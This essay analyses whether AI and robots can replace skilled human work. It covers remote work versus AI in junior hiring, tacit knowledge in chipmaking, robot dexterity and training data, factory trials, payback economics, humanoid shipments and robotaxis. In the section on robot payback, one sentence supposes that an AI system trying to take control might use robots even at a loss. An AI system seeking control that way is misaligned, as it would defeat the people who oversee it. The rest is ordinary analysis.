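Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in the junior share of new hires. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Most jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home, so a study that looks only at AI may pick up the effect of remote work. When the paper considered the two separately, higher exposure to either predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025.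 When it considered them together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The proposed mechanism also partly involves tacit knowledge. Beginners are harder to supervise from a distance and learn more slowly away from experienced colleagues, so firms have less reason to hire them. If this is right, software didn't cause the decline, but the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge still explains part of it.

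The evidence doesn't settle the matter. In the payroll data, accounting for remote work only reduces the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations from about 18 percentage points to 15. But a study by the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work and no consistent harm in those exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026).

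Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, which is evidence against AI as the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work and AI could both explain the decline, with remote work putting routine office tasks into a form machines could read. It would have done this partly by creating the sort of records that learning systems need.

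### If the chip workers vanished

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee proposes a more extreme test of what machines could learn. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. He says thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as the settings one machine needs to avoid a particular problem.

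A worker could tell a colleague those settings, so Lee's example is what Collins calls relational knowledge. The surviving machines might even still hold the settings. But the people restarting the fab would be less likely to know why engineers had chosen them, or what to change when a new batch of chemicals behaved differently.

The first of Cotra's two replies is that companies will already have trained AI systems to do this work, because automating it is profitable. Fabs look like good places to try, since they already measure how many working chips they produce. Lee doubts the incentive, because he suspects that most routine work in fabs is already automated and that replacing the remaining staff would save salaries without making a fab much faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer,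 can supply. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable.

Their interviewer, Clara Collier, raises a harder problem. Chip production depends on a long chain of suppliers, and training a system on one supplier's narrow process may earn little. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle such work. They could perform the physical tasks, but a small supplier may have few records from which they could learn what its staff know.

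Her other reply is that sufficiently intelligent systems could relearn the work by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. This wouldn't require anyone to have kept records, but the pace would depend on how long each attempt takes. Chipmaking is slow to learn this way because a silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps over weeks or months before anyone can test the finished chips. A better engineer, human or artificial, would learn more from each failure but would still have to wait for the next wafer.

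TSMC's first fab in Arizona shows how people pass on this knowledge. In July 2023 the company postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, saying that too few local workers had the skills to install the equipment. Arizona building unions disputed that explanation. TSMC sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help train the local workers. The fab began volume production at the end of 2024, and TSMC reported that the proportion of working chips was comparable to that in its Taiwanese fabs.

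TSMC owned the relevant records and had a strong reason to get the fab running, yet it still sent people. This suggests that it had not yet put the necessary know-how into documents or software, which Cotra's first reply requires, although sending technicians may just have been easier. The Arizona case is much less informative about her second reply, because the workers there had teachers. It is also hard to judge Lee's "decades" from this case, because a delay of months with experts present is weak evidence of how long the same work would take without them. The British and Soviet bomb programmes are closer to his scenario, and they took years rather than decades.

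Intel has long used a method called Copy Exactly, in which a new fab copies a proven one, including details that nobody has shown to matter. An AI system with a fab's complete operating records could do something similar, and might restart a familiar production line much sooner than Lee expects. It would have more trouble reproducing the suppliers' work, because their staff may never have had a reason to record what they knew.

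## Manual skill and why robots find it hard

An AI system that knew everything a heating engineer knows would still need hands to fit the boiler. Robots have become much better at moving around, and one can now outrun any human sprinter. But robots are still slow and unreliable at handling objects, which most physical work involves. Researchers disagree about why, and the reason matters because better software would remove some of the suggested obstacles but not others.

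### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a pattern now called Moravec's paradox: skills that are easy for people are often hard for machines, and vice versa. When a computer first beat a world chess champion, a person had to move its pieces. Twenty years later, the program that beat the Go champion couldn't place its own stones either (Physical Intelligence, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*, 2025).

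Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, gives the usual evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors handled physical objects every day but rarely had to do calculus, so our brains evolved to be very good at handling objects, while mathematics feels hard. Because we handle objects without noticing any effort, we underestimate how difficult it is.

This plausibly explains why people misjudge the difficulty, but it is a poor guide to which skills machines will lack. Recognising objects by sight is a very old ability, and computers learned to do it from labelled pictures. Running is old too, yet a robot at a Beijing competition in 2026 ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under Usain Bolt's world record. People also tend to remember the surprising cases and overlook counterexamples to the paradox, which include tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as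 telling red from green, and tasks that are hard for both, such as forecasting share prices.

Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to missing data. Models can learn from the text and captioned pictures that fill the web, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, partly because everyone can already do it and partly because nobody can put it into words. If this is right, Moravec's paradox is largely Polanyi's paradox again, and robots could learn manual skills once someone recorded enough examples. Physical Intelligence sells robot models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But its explanation fits the exceptions better than the evolutionary one does, since engineers can very easily produce practice data for running.

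### Why a can is harder than a dance

They produce that data in simulation. A dancing robot mainly has to predict the behaviour of its own body, and its makers know the weight of every part. As one robot maker told Understanding AI (2026), "the floor doesn't do anything". Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, says in *Introducing Helix 02* that it trained balance and walking entirely in simulation, using 200,000 virtual environments at once, and that the resulting network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

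Moving around also requires less precision than handling objects. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, note that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. Even a robot that performs a practised routine well may fail if something unexpected gets in the way. According to Hindustan Times, Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, in which the robot performs moves it has practised but falls over at a kerb that wasn't in the simulation.

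Picking up a drinks can is harder because the can responds. Suppose two fingers press on opposite sides of it, each with force N. Friction holds the can up only if

2μN ≥ mg,

where mg is the can's weight and μ measures how much the surfaces grip each other. A full can weighs about 3.6 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3.6 newtons. If condensation halves μ, each finger must press twice as hard. Too much force dents the can, and an open can dents more easily than a sealed one. A camera can't measure μ, and the robot has to get N right within a fraction of a second of making contact.

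A bag of crisps changes shape as the fingers close, and the weight in a glass of water shifts when the glass tilts. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, explains that simulators model this badly because contacts keep changing, materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic features of each surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop the glass. Simulations look realistic, but robots trained in them often fail with real objects.

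People handle objects largely by touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before it falls.

### How developers train a robot

Nobody can write down the right finger forces for every object, so developers now mostly use machine learning. A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on many robot tasks, that turns images and instructions into movements. Many developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from the web what a sponge looks like and what people use it for. They then train it to imitate people. The model receives the camera images, the instruction and the position of each joint, and learns to produce the movement a person chose at that moment.

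Those answers come mainly from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. The operator may wear a virtual-reality headset or move a second copy of the robot, which the first one mirrors. A computer records the video and the exact position of every motor. A typical project records hundreds of repetitions of an activity that lasts 10 to 30 seconds.

Video of people working is much cheaper, but it contains no motor commands. Figure pays people to film themselves doing tasks such as cooking, cleaning and changing oil. *Introducing Index* claims that the resulting dataset, Index, has contributors in 108 countries and receives 30 minutes of new video every second. Figure filters the uploads, checks for fraud, discards near-duplicates and adds descriptions. An earlier project, described in Figure's *Project Go-Big*, used only first-person human video to teach a robot to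 navigate cluttered rooms, which is easier to learn from video than folding a towel.

Simulation supplies further practice, especially for balance. Reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts can then make a skill faster and more reliable.

The last step is often fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on demonstrations of one task. Rivière and Denain describe a test by the Toyota Research Institute that compared a fine-tuned general model with networks each trained for a single task. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the general model did at least as well on nearly every task. This suggests that training on one task helps with others, as it does in language models.

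The finished network also has to react quickly. Figure's *Helix* describes a two-part design in which a slower part interprets the scene and the instruction, and a faster part issues movement commands 200 times a second. The robot can therefore correct a slipping grasp without waiting for the slower part to revise the plan.

### Ten of Holson's fifteen tasks

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges that he thought would be hard for the best robots, though an eight-year-old could do most of them. They included opening doors, turning a sock inside out, using a key and peeling an orange. He believed at the time that home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

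Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence said it had demonstrated ten of them. On average, its robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and got 72 per cent of the way through a task. For comparison, the company fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier robot training, which never completed a task and got 9 per cent of the way through on average. These are the company's own figures, but an outsider chose the tasks, so the results are more informative than a demonstration the company designed itself.

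Each success took a lot of preparation. Turning the sock inside out required 176 successful demonstrations, or about eight hours of data. Almost every task took the robots four to ten times as long as a person. Physical Intelligence doesn't count the orange as a success because its robot needed a metal tool, which the rules forbid. It didn't attempt to hang up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, because the gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

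The result with the key shows how narrow such a skill can be. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Nobody had shown it opening a different one. Customers would expect a robot locksmith to open unfamiliar locks, and a robot heating engineer to work on boilers that weren't in its training data.

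Holson published a harder list of robot tasks in January 2026, including hammering a nail, catching an egg and making a bed. More than seven months later, *Understanding AI* found no announced solution to any of them. Figure has since reported that its robots can make beds, although the company set its own rules for what counted as success.

### Unfamiliar homes and objects

A firm can justify collecting eight hours of data for a task that a robot will repeat all year, but a householder can't justify doing so for new towels. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes generalisation, the ability to do a task in a new setting or with new objects, as a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity. Even a commercial robot may lack this ability. In a Chinese pharmacy warehouse that *Understanding AI* visited in May 2026, the maker had to retrain the robot for every new product it was to pick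 up.

Figure's trial of Helix 2.5, announced on 17 September 2026, is the largest reported test of this ability in homes. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, said the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where its robots had never worked. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels or make a bed. Figure had collected the training data elsewhere, using none of the test objects. For each task, the robot ran the same fixed version of the network in all 30 homes.

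An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole job, with a limit of one minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. The towel's four corners had to end up within an inch of one another. If a person stepped in for safety, the attempt counted as a failure.

Figure says the robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 per cent. The counts come from Леви's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure also tested a network with the same design and the same data on the three tasks, but no earlier training on Index. It succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts according to Infobae, or 8.3 per cent according to Kommersant. The people judging the attempts didn't know which network they were watching.

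That comparison is good evidence that video of people can teach a robot something useful about handling objects, provided the company reported it accurately, but no independent group has checked it. The 56 per cent is harder to interpret because Figure chose the tasks, and rented homes may be tidier than homes where families live. The test also covered new places and objects but no new tasks. Market Business News reports that Figure cautions it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

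Figure also trained four networks on different amounts of Index, the largest eight times the smallest. Errors in predicting movements on unseen data fell steadily with each doubling, and extrapolating from the smaller runs accurately predicted the error of the largest. This suggests that more video will keep improving the predictions. It doesn't show how often the robot would succeed in making a bed, since a small improvement in predicted movements could raise its success rate a lot or hardly at all.

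### Tasks that last for hours

Fitting a boiler takes hours and involves many different steps, and robots have had little success with such work. The longest tasks on Holson's second list, taking out the rubbish and frying an egg, take a person five minutes at most. Some robots run all day, but they repeat a short task. In one test that Rivière and Denain describe, a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4 per cent. Each napkin took less than two minutes, and the robot didn't need to remember the previous one.

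Errors accumulate in longer jobs. If each of a job's n steps succeeds with probability p, and any failure ruins the whole job, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete a 100-step job only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it would finish 90 per cent of the time. People do better than this because they notice and correct their mistakes. Figure says Helix 2.5 has begun to do so, for example by walking back round a bed to straighten a fold.

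Memory is another limit. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a method that helps its models with tasks longer than ten minutes. The method condenses earlier observations into text, and *Understanding AI* puts the limit of the resulting memory at about 15 minutes.

Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, thinks robot companies should concentrate on skills lasting five to ten minutes and expects general AI companies to solve the longer planning. This division makes less sense when the plan depends on what the worker discovers during the job, as it does when a heating engineer comes across a damp cupboard.

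### A language model at the controls

A general model may eventually do more than the planning. OpenAI did not design GPT-6 Astra for robots, but people began connecting it to robot arms soon after its release in September 2026. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap arm, brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and after five rounds it produced a good painting. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, published on 1 October, reports that Astra briefly led a robot-control benchmark called RoboDojo, ahead of models that companies had built for robotics.

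Astra decides where the gripper should go, and conventional software works out the angle of each joint. In tests reported by Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The block can land anywhere in the bowl, but the puzzle piece has to meet the edge of the slot at the right angle and with the right pressure.

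Astra is also slow. It stops for seconds at a time to work out its next move, and when someone had it control a walking robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds. One researcher who spoke to *Understanding Robots* thought a single large model could eventually handle both the reasoning and the movement, but another doubted it because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on a robot, which would probably still need a smaller model of its own in case the internet connection failed.

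### Touch, data or control

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that robots lack the right kind of data. Brooks has built robots for decades and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He points out that when neural networks learned to recognise speech and images, engineers first converted the raw signal into a form that preserved what human ears and eyes use. They could do this because people had spent a century learning to record and transmit sound and pictures. Nobody has comparable technology for touch, so a robot trained on video never gets the information a person's fingers provide.

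His evidence includes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she drops matches, fumbles and takes about four times as long. She can still see, and can still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

But she did light the match, so the films show that touch makes handling faster and surer, but not whether a machine could manage without it. The results on Holson's tasks also count against the stronger claim that handling requires touch. Brooks had cited Holson's list as an example of what robots couldn't do, mentioning the shirt and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported success with the peanut butter. A robot also managed to turn a key, which Holson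 had called "a crazy hard precision skill especially without any force sensing". But a slow robot that fails half the time is roughly what Brooks's argument would lead us to expect.

Figure's own designs also partly support Brooks, who criticised the company for relying on video. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes adding force measurements to an earlier robot as a basic sense of touch. Figure's later robot has touch sensors and cameras in its hands, which the company says let it pick out single pills and measure doses with a syringe.

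Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, puts more weight on the amount of data. He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, a robot dataset of the same size as the vision-language model's would take 100,000 years. More operators would help, but every eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data, he told The Robot Report in *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

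The 100,000-year estimate depends on how fast data is collected, which companies can change. Ten thousand robots recording around the clock would need ten years. At Figure's rate of 30 minutes of video per second, collecting 100,000 years of footage would take about 56 years, or seven months with the hundredfold increase the company says it is working towards. Goldberg would object that this isn't robot data, because nobody has solved the problem of recovering exact finger movements from flat video. Helix 2.5 is evidence that robots can learn from such video anyway. How much data robots need is also unclear. Goldberg thinks they need more than language models do, while Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of data for most of Holson's tasks once its model had general robot training.

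Goldberg accepts that enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, so he considers the barrier temporary. He proposes to shorten the delay by using conventional engineering to get robots into paid work, where they can collect data. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data this way in four years, although all of it is about parcels. Goldberg doesn't expect humanoid butlers or surgeons within ten years. Brooks thought in 2025 that even a profitable humanoid with minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. At the other extreme, Alex Gajewski of the robotics laboratory Pantograph expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

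Ajeya Cotra and Damon Binder, who has estimated how fast an automated economy could grow, think the limit is in the robot's control, not its body. Teleoperation offers a way to test this, because if a person can do a job through a robot, the robot's body is good enough for that job. At a Tesla event in 2024, Optimus robots served drinks to guests, apparently with people controlling them remotely. This suggests that the robots' hardware was good enough to tend a bar but their software was not.

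The test is less informative when the operator fails, because the controls may not give the operator a good sense of touch. Robots' bodies do limit them in some ways, as with the gripper that wouldn't fit into a sleeve. Brooks adds that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. According to *Hindustan Times*, the best robot hands may now match human hands for dexterity, but not for sensitivity.

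Astra's results suggest that whether a better controller is enough depends on the task. It was enough to put a block in a bowl, so more intelligence can improve existing robots at similarly coarse work. The puzzle piece may need better touch, faster control or both, and we can't tell which from Huxiu's figures. Much of fitting a boiler is lifting, positioning and following a plan, where a better controller should help. Tightening a joint behind the boiler, where no camera can see it, is more like the puzzle piece.

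## From a working robot to millions in use

A heating firm that watched a robot fit one boiler would still need to know, before buying it, how often it fails, how long it takes, who repairs it and whether it might fall on a customer. Factories need much the same information. The International Federation of Robotics says in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) that humanoids must match existing machines on cycle time (how long one repetition takes), energy use, maintenance cost, durability and safety. Buyers can rarely learn these things from a demonstration, because the maker can show its best attempt.

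### Failures in a shift

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, has 15 humanoid robots loading metal parts into its machines. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, the robots succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. They take 35 to 40 seconds for each part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker.

At 40 seconds a part, 15 robots working without a break would attempt 10,800 loads in an eight-hour shift, and a 98 per cent success rate would mean 216 failures. The table shows the number of failures at different success rates, and how often a robot would finish a 100-step job if each step had the same success rate.

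| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing a 100-step job | Failed loads per shift, 15 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 216 |
| 99% | 37% | 108 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 11 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 1 |

At a 98 per cent success rate, a load fails about every two minutes. If a person needs a minute to fix each failure, the robots take up nearly half of that person's shift. At 99.99 per cent, the same person could oversee hundreds of robots. The robots may fix some failures themselves, so the burden could be smaller, but the last two percentage points matter much more to a buyer than a video makes apparent.

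The robots couldn't hold the parts steadily at first, so engineers put them through about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice. A success rate above 95 per cent is achievable in a laboratory, but the factory has oil stains, changing light and people walking past. City News Service reports that only data from the production line raised the rate above 98 per cent.

### Repair, safety and installation

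Uptime is the share of scheduled time in which a machine can work. If a robot runs for an average time F between failures and each repair takes an average time R, its uptime is F/(F + R). In his debate with Ajeya Cotra about self-sufficient AI, Timothy B. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week, so that it has to go back to the factory. If the repair also takes a week, uptime is 50 per cent. If a technician with a spare motor could fix it in two hours, uptime would be nearly 99 per cent, even if the new motor wore out just as quickly. A large fleet therefore needs local technicians and a supply of parts.

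Humanoids are harder to make safe around people than ordinary factory robots. A factory can put a fixed arm behind a fence and cut its power when someone opens the gate. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its legs to stay upright, so cutting its power may make it fall on someone nearby.

The buyer also has to fit the robot into the workplace, which engineers call integration. Sacra's *Standard Bots lowers automation minimums* explains that tooling, cameras, safety equipment and programming can add a lot to the cost of a cheap robot arm, which prices out smaller manufacturers. Integration can also affect how well a robot works. The Chinese company JAKA says on-site engineering support cut the time its wheeled robot takes to handle a container from 105 seconds to 28, according to UA.News' *China's JAKA Unveils a Wheeled Humanoid and an Industrial Robot*.

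### How soon a robot pays for itself

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night. Binder assumes that the robot is controlled by an AI system as capable as a person. A robot working at ZhaoFeng's reported pace does about 40 per cent as much as a worker, so it would save about $12 an hour and take about 2,500 hours to pay for itself.

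A fuller calculation is

hours to payback = (P + I) / (w·s·u − m),

where P is the robot's price, I is the cost of installing it, w is the worker's hourly cost, s is the robot's speed as a fraction of the worker's, u is its uptime, and m is the hourly cost of supervision and repair. Suppose uptime is 80 per cent, one $30-an-hour supervisor looks after 15 robots, repairs cost $1 an hour, and installation costs as much as the robot. These four figures are only illustrative, but none is especially pessimistic. The table adds them one at a time.

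| Assumption added | Scheduled hours to payback | Running day and night | One eight-hour shift, six days a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's robot | 1,000 | 6 weeks | 5 months |
| ZhaoFeng's pace | 2,500 | 15 weeks | 1 year |
| 80% uptime | 3,125 | 19 weeks | 15 months |
| Supervision and repair | 4,545 | 27 weeks | 22 months |
| Installation | 9,091 | 1 year | 3.6 years |

A robot that pays for itself in 3.6 years could still be a good investment, but only if it lasts that long, and few humanoids have been in use long enough to tell. The number of shifts a factory runs matters as much as anything about the robot, so a factory that closes at night can't get Binder's six-week payback, however good the software becomes.

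If better software made the robot as fast as a person and nothing else changed, the payback period for a robot working one shift a day would fall from 3.6 years to just over one.

General Robots, a newsletter by someone who works in robotics, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It estimates that a robot working one shift saves about $75,000 a year in labour and costs $26,000 a year to run, for a net saving of $49,000. It adds that an hour of robot work is worth less than an hour of human work, partly because robots are slow. At ZhaoFeng's pace, the labour saving falls to $30,000 and the net saving to $4,000 a year.

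A firm that could hire people instead has little reason to buy robots that won't pay for themselves. An AI system trying to take control might use robots even at a loss if people would not work for it at any wage, but it would still have to deal with the robots' failures and repairs.

### What the factory trials leave unclear

The ZhaoFeng figures come from a market analyst's article. Kiến Thức's *15 robot hình người Trung Quốc chậm hơn công nhân 2,7 lần*, a Vietnamese report on the same trial, repeats most of them but adds no independent measurement. Neither gives the robots' price, the hours people spent supervising them or the cost of repairs.

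It is also unclear how much the robots worked. The analyst reports about 1,000 hours of running time and more than 60,000 parts loaded after a year. At 35 to 40 seconds each, 60,000 parts take roughly 580 to 670 hours. If the 1,000 hours is the total for all 15 robots, they spent around 60 per cent of it loading parts, but each ran for only about 67 hours in the year. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it was loading parts for only about 4 per cent of that time. Either way, they did far less than Binder's robot would. Kiến Thức says Leju, the robots' maker, ran the trial partly to collect training data, which may explain why they did so little.

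ZhaoFeng's slow pace is typical. UBTech, another Chinese maker, admits that its Walker S2 reaches only 30 to 50 per cent of a worker's productivity, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The company hopes to reach 80 per cent by 2027. A person also has to change the robot's hands when it switches tasks.

A trial at a tablet factory in Nanchang went better. Four AgiBot robots checked finished tablets for an eight-hour shift at about the speed of human workers. 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника* reports 310 units an hour with a success rate above 99.9 per cent, which would mean two or three failures in the shift. These figures appear to be the company's own, and a single shift is too short to show much about wear. But the trial suggests that humanoids can match human speed at some tasks when the objects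 and the workplace vary little.

Outside China, Figure ran a pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots loaded sheet metal for ten hours every working day and helped produce 30,000 cars, according to Robozaps, a robot seller's blog. The blog also mentions a 99 per cent success rate and no human interventions during a shift, but those were BMW's targets rather than measured results. It estimates that a $130,000 robot would pay for itself in under two years if it replaced half a worker. Half a worker is a reasonable guess given the Chinese figures.

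Even a slow humanoid can make sense for a firm that often changes its products. A fixed arm can load a part in as little as ten seconds, but at smaller firms someone has to adapt it each time the product changes, so people often do the loading instead. But Lee expects factories to keep choosing simpler machines for most tasks. A cheap fixed robot may do 90 per cent of a task if a person puts the box of parts beside it, so the factory doesn't need to pay for a robot that can walk.

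### Five million arms and some humanoids

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, counts 5 million in use at the end of 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, about 7 per cent a year, annual installations would take a decade to double.

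South Korea has 1,066 of these robots for every 10,000 factory employees, seven times the world average of 152, according to IFR's *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). Manufacturers everywhere can buy much the same robot arms, so most of that gap must come from wages, the mix of industries and access to capital. Better robots wouldn't directly change any of these.

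Humanoid shipments are growing much faster, but estimates of the totals differ widely. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the robotics federation's count of about 7,000 sales in 2025 for industrial and professional use. The analyst who described ZhaoFeng puts the number at about 18,000 for China alone. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports two worldwide estimates, 19,100 and just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each count includes, since the federation, for example, leaves out robots sold to consumers and armed forces.

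The latest figures come from Counterpoint Research, which counted 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. It counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Bank of America had forecast 90,000 for the year, so makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter to reach it.

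Shipment numbers are a poor measure of how much work humanoid robots do. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 did no productive work, because the buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data. Carmakers were testing a few in each plant, or a few dozen at most. Much of the growth in 2026 came from robots that greet and guide people in shops, amusement parks and stations, while most industrial use was still experimental.

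### Prices and joints

International Data Corporation, a market research firm, counted nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and valued them at $740 million, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. That is about $30,000 each, the same as Binder's price, but the average includes small models such as Unitree's child-sized G1, which sells for around $13,500. Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus.

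Prices should fall as production grows. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd starts from a cost of about $100,000 for a humanoid and assumes that each doubling of production cuts it by 20 per cent, as happened with solar panels. After ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times today's output, the cost would be about $11,000. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate, which Todd says has ranged from 5 to 40 per cent in other industries. At 5 per cent the robot would cost $60,000, and at 40 per cent it would cost an implausible $600.

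Joints are one of the parts that could hold production back. Each combines a motor, sensors and precision gears that must turn with almost no slack. EYOU Robot, a Shanghai company, sold 95,000 joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, according to *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. If a humanoid needs 30 joints, a million is enough for about 33,000 robots. Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 would require 36 million joints that year. That is a big increase, but EYOU expects its own shipments to grow about tenfold in a single year.

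Assembly doesn't look like the main limit either. A new production line in Foshan can make one Leju robot every 30 minutes and more than 10,000 a year, according to People's Daily's *Automated humanoids production line in place*. For now, makers seem to have more trouble finding useful work for humanoids than building them.

### Delivery robots and driverless cars

Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at about four miles an hour, had useful work from the start. In the debate, Cotra and Lee discuss why they didn't spread faster. Lee had seen them working at George Mason University six years earlier and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects a combination of the engineering needed to make them reliable and easy to repair, the cost of the people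 who maintain them, and thin profits. He doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough.

Driverless cars have a longer history. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself along a desert course of about 140 miles. The best entrant covered less than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar race the following year, and Google started its own driverless-car project in 2009.

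Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020. In October 2020, Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, began offering the public rides near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.

The forecasters underestimated how hard rare situations would be to handle. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate to 99.99 per cent, but how long that would take proved very hard to predict. A car that drives well on an ordinary day still has to cope with a police officer waving it through a red light, or a mattress on the motorway, and such events are too rare to provide many examples.

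Rare events also make safety slow to prove. If a driver causes deaths at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−λn). Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation used this in *Driving to Safety* (2016), when Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its car does at least as well. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Crashes without deaths give earlier evidence because they are much more common.

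Companies also needed permission, which in the United States comes mainly from states, and their rules differ. In 2018, Arizona explicitly allowed cars with no one inside. California requires permits from two agencies, and it did not allow Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour until August 2023. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year.

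Waymo kept expanding and had 4,000 cars in 15 US cities in October 2026, according to Ramirez's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. Bloomberg estimates, repeated in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), put more than 1,200 in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver. By September, Waymo was completing more than half a million paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026). About 357,000 of those rides were in California, but nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger, according to Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

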